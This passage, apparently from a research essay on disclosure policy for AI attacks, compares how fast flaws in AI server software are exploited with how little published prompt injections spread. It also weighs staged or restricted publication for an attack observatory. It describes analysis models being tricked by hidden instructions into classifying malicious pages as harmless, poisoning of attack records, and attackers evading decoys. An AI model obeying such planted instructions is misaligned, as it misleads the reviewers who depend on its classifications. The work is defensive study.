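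The search could also have missed copies that were worded unusually or sent in private emails. The result is decent evidence that published prompts did not spread widely across ordinary websites, but weaker evidence that criminals ignored them.

Low uptake also doesn't mean existing defences would stop a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who knew how each one worked, and reported that the attackers could get past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

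### Server flaws: hours to the first attempt

Attackers take up conventional flaws in AI server software much faster. Langflow, a popular program for building AI agents with little code, had two serious flaws that let strangers run commands on a server without a password. The first became widely known in April 2025. Ullrich (2025), in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*, reports that a security company published a detailed explanation with a working example on 9 April. His organisation's decoys recorded their first attempt the next day and a marked rise two days later. In a podcast soon afterwards, Ullrich (2025) put the total at about a thousand attempts and said they probably came from a single source using Tor, a network that conceals its users' addresses.

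In several cases from 2026, attackers acted before anyone had published a working example. The security company Sysdig attributes this to advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) covers the second Langflow flaw, and its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) covers one in LMDeploy, a program for running models. Clark's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) describes a scan for PraisonAI, which coordinates AI agents. Paganini's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) reports that Sysdig also recorded an attack on Marimo, a program for analysing data and running code. The 36-hour figure for LiteLLM comes from The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026).

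| Software | Flaw disclosed (2026) | Time to first recorded attempt | What the visitor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 17 March | 20 hours | Tested whether the server would run a command |
| Marimo | 8 April | 9 hours 41 minutes | Stole credentials |
| LMDeploy | 21 April | 12 hours 31 minutes | Used the server to probe its internal network |
| LiteLLM | April | Within 36 hours | Attacked the database behind the server |
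| PraisonAI | 11 May | 3 hours 44 minutes | Checked for the flaw and left |

The shortest time in the table is PraisonAI's, and it is for the mildest activity. A scanner requested a list of agents, which was enough to confirm the flaw, but never tried to start one. The earliest activity against Langflow also only tested the flaw. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the first data theft shortly before the 25-hour mark.

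These times also depend on which date they are counted from. LMDeploy's developers posted a notice in their code repository on 18 April, three days before GitHub added it to its main list of advisories. The flaw entered the US national vulnerability database on 20 April. Counting from these dates gives about 84 hours and 30 hours respectively, instead of 12 and a half. Sysdig counts from the main list because notices in individual repositories are hard to search. That starting point is reasonable for an attacker who watches for new flaws in general, but someone following LMDeploy could have known much earlier.

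Sysdig set up its Langflow and LMDeploy decoys only after the advisories appeared, so it could not have recorded earlier attacks, and the first attempts elsewhere may have come sooner. But companies are more likely to write about a flaw that is attacked within four hours than one that goes a year without an attack, so the cases in the table are probably faster than average. Sysdig also sells software that detects attacks in progress, which it recommends as the way to deal with such short warning times.

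There seem to have been few early attackers. Attempts to exploit the second Langflow flaw came from six addresses in the 48 hours after disclosure, but Sysdig thinks four of them probably belonged to one operator and the other two to another. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), CISA also confirmed that attackers had used the flaw, adding it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March and giving federal agencies until 8 April to install the fix.

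That deadline came three weeks after the advisory, close to the median of about 20 days that organisations take to install patches, according to Sysdig. In the model's terms, d is still low when the first newcomers arrive. A few early attackers can do a lot of harm in that time, since a Langflow server often holds the keys to other services.

Sysdig also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how soon people exploit new flaws. The median delay fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because flaws disclosed in late 2024 had been public for less than 771 days by March 2026, so any with very long delays would still be missing from the data. Measuring the true decline would require recalculating the medians with the same follow-up period for every year.

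### Why server flaws attract faster attacks

An attacker can test a server flaw with one request and see at once whether it worked. The same request usually works on every unpatched copy, so the attacker can automate it against thousands of machines. But someone who copies a planted instruction onto a web page has to wait for an AI assistant to read it, and the assistant may ignore it or lack the tools to carry it out. Unless the instruction makes the assistant contact the attacker, the attacker may never learn what happened.

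Publishing a flaw in a model server carries different risks from publishing an example of a planted instruction. People who already scan for server flaws can use a detailed advisory immediately. Attackers may have little interest in planting an instruction until assistants with valuable permissions are common enough to make it worth waiting for one to read it. Jailbreaks are closer to server flaws, because the person who tries one sees the model's answer immediately.

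### What happened to attack volume

Records of conventional attacks from before chatbots support parts of both arguments about publication. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus software. They started with malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched older records to see whether anyone had downloaded the same files before the flaws became public.

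A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Security researchers had not known that 11 of these were in use so early. For 15 of the 18, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000.

Attackers already knew about these flaws, as supporters of disclosure would expect, but many more began exploiting them after disclosure. In the model, n would be far larger than 100. However, Bilge and Dumitras looked specifically for flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, so their 18 cases don't show how often attackers know about a flaw first. They also measured the rise in attacks by counting new malicious files. Some of these may have been repackaged copies of the same attack, though they doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase.

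A rise in attacks after disclosure doesn't show what would have happened if the information had come out more slowly. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws whose disclosure was limited. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began earlier, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but their total volume was about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* reports a similar pattern in security alerts from 960 clients of an American company. Immediate disclosure made attacks spread faster and slightly more widely, but slightly reduced their total volume.

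Even if the total number of attacks stays the same, they can do more harm if they come earlier. If 1,000 attacks arrive in the week before most companies have installed a patch, more will succeed than if they arrive a month later. These studies therefore give some support for delaying publication, provided that defenders use the extra time.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a stronger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff are overloaded. If this still holds, the many flaws that AI models are now finding in ordinary software make full disclosure riskier than it was in 2015. Neither study covers jailbreaks or prompt injections, for which there seems to be no comparable measurement.

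### Attacks on the observatory itself

Attackers can also try to change the records, most simply by submitting false ones. If an observatory accepted anonymous reports without checking them, a rival could submit a harmless sentence from the kettle shop's website as an attack. Detectors built from the record might then block the shop's page. An attacker could also submit hundreds of slightly altered copies of an unimportant prompt so that analysts spend their time on the copies and overlook a more serious attack.

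Decoy servers are open to the same kind of interference because anyone can send them requests. Ollure's busiest visitor skewed its totals, apparently without trying to. Someone who wanted to create a false trend could do so easily, especially if the observatory's headline figure was a count of requests.

An observatory can reproduce each submitted attack before accepting it and test any resulting rule on harmless text. It can also limit how much one contributor affects the totals, or prioritize patterns that appear in at least two separate sources. That would keep out many false reports but delay the first genuine report of a new attack.

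Attackers may also be able to manipulate the AI models that Google and Cisco use to process suspicious pages and new reports, because these models may follow instructions hidden in the text. An attacker might describe a page as a security lesson and instruct the model to classify it as harmless. If people reviewed only the pages that the model had classified as suspicious, they would miss the mistake.

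The model doing the analysis should therefore have no access to unpublished records or outside tools that it doesn't need for the task. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the items it marked as harmless, though a small sample will usually miss rare tricks.

Attackers can also avoid an observatory. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that automated attackers can recognise some decoys and stay away, and Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that every layer of their decoy can be detected. As more attackers learn to recognise a decoy, it will record fewer attacks even if real servers receive just as many. To check for this, operators can run a newly designed decoy alongside the old one. If the new one receives far more visits, attackers have probably learned to recognise the old one.

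### Delaying publication

Delaying publication works best when one organisation can protect everyone. The company behind a hosted chatbot can add a filter for all its users at once, so a researcher loses little by reporting a jailbreak to the company first and publishing later. In the model, d would already be high when the first newcomers read about the attack.

Keeping quiet can also slow down defenders, because thousands of separate owners run their own model servers and most learn about patches from public announcements. Langflow's developers released their 2025 fix about two weeks before the attacks Ullrich recorded, but the release notes described it as a routine change to how the program checks who is using it. Ullrich says the flaw went largely unnoticed, at least by him, until the detailed explanation appeared. The quiet release may have kept attackers away for those two weeks, but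 it also gave administrators no obvious reason to update urgently.

### Leaving out details

An advisory could state which versions are affected and how serious the flaw is without explaining how to exploit it. The LMDeploy advisory also named the affected file and the vulnerable parameter, explained the cause and included sample code. Sysdig argues that an AI model could turn such a description into a working attack. That is plausible, but Sysdig's decoy recorded only the attacker's requests, which don't show how the attacker wrote them.

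Some published details help both attackers and defenders. An administrator who can't update Langflow right away needs to know which part of its interface to block, which is also the part an attacker needs to find. Leaving out that detail would slow the attacker but deprive the administrator of a temporary defence.

Anyone can compare the old and repaired versions of an open-source program to see what changed. Clark thinks AI now lets attackers work back from a patch to an exploit within minutes. If he is right, leaving details out of an advisory gains very little time once the patch is public. Leaving out details should work better for hosted models, because outsiders can't see what the developer changed.

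For a jailbreak or a planted instruction, an observatory could describe the technique and its effect but withhold the working text. Developers would know what to look for, and an inexperienced attacker would have to do more of the work. However, researchers would still need some way to obtain the original text, because a description alone isn't enough to measure how well a detector handles the attack, and small changes in wording can decide whether a prompt works.

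### Restricting who can see it

Tiered access gives the full text to a smaller group. The affected developers might receive it first, then approved researchers and companies that run detectors, while the public gets a description. Khodayari and colleagues use a simple version by making researchers apply for the addresses of the affected websites.

The model allows a rough comparison between publishing a pattern and keeping it secret. With publication, 62 attacks succeeded at d = 0.6. If a private group kept the pattern secret and no attacker changed his wording, fewer attacks would succeed once the group's detectors covered more than 38% of them. A few large providers could probably reach that coverage for an attack on hosted assistants, but they could not reach it for an attack on servers that thousands of people run themselves.

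Attackers might notice a detector even if its rules are private, because their prompts stop working. They can then reword those prompts without seeing the rules, which reduces the advantage of secrecy. Sharing patterns only within a private group also leaves out small companies, though those that use a large provider's assistant would benefit from that provider's membership.

Larger groups protect more people but are more likely to leak. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a pattern in a given month, a group of 50 would have a 39% chance of at least one leak that month, and a group of 500 would have a 99% chance. An observatory with hundreds of members should therefore treat restricted access as a way to gain time, and plan what it will publish if a pattern leaks early.

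Observatories could test these policies instead of relying on analogies with older software flaws. For low-risk patterns, such as instructions to produce useless output, an observatory could choose at random which to publish in full and which to describe without the exact wording, then count how often each appeared on the web over the next six months. Its searches would have to recognise reworded copies, because people who saw only the description would write their own versions, which a search for the original wording would miss.
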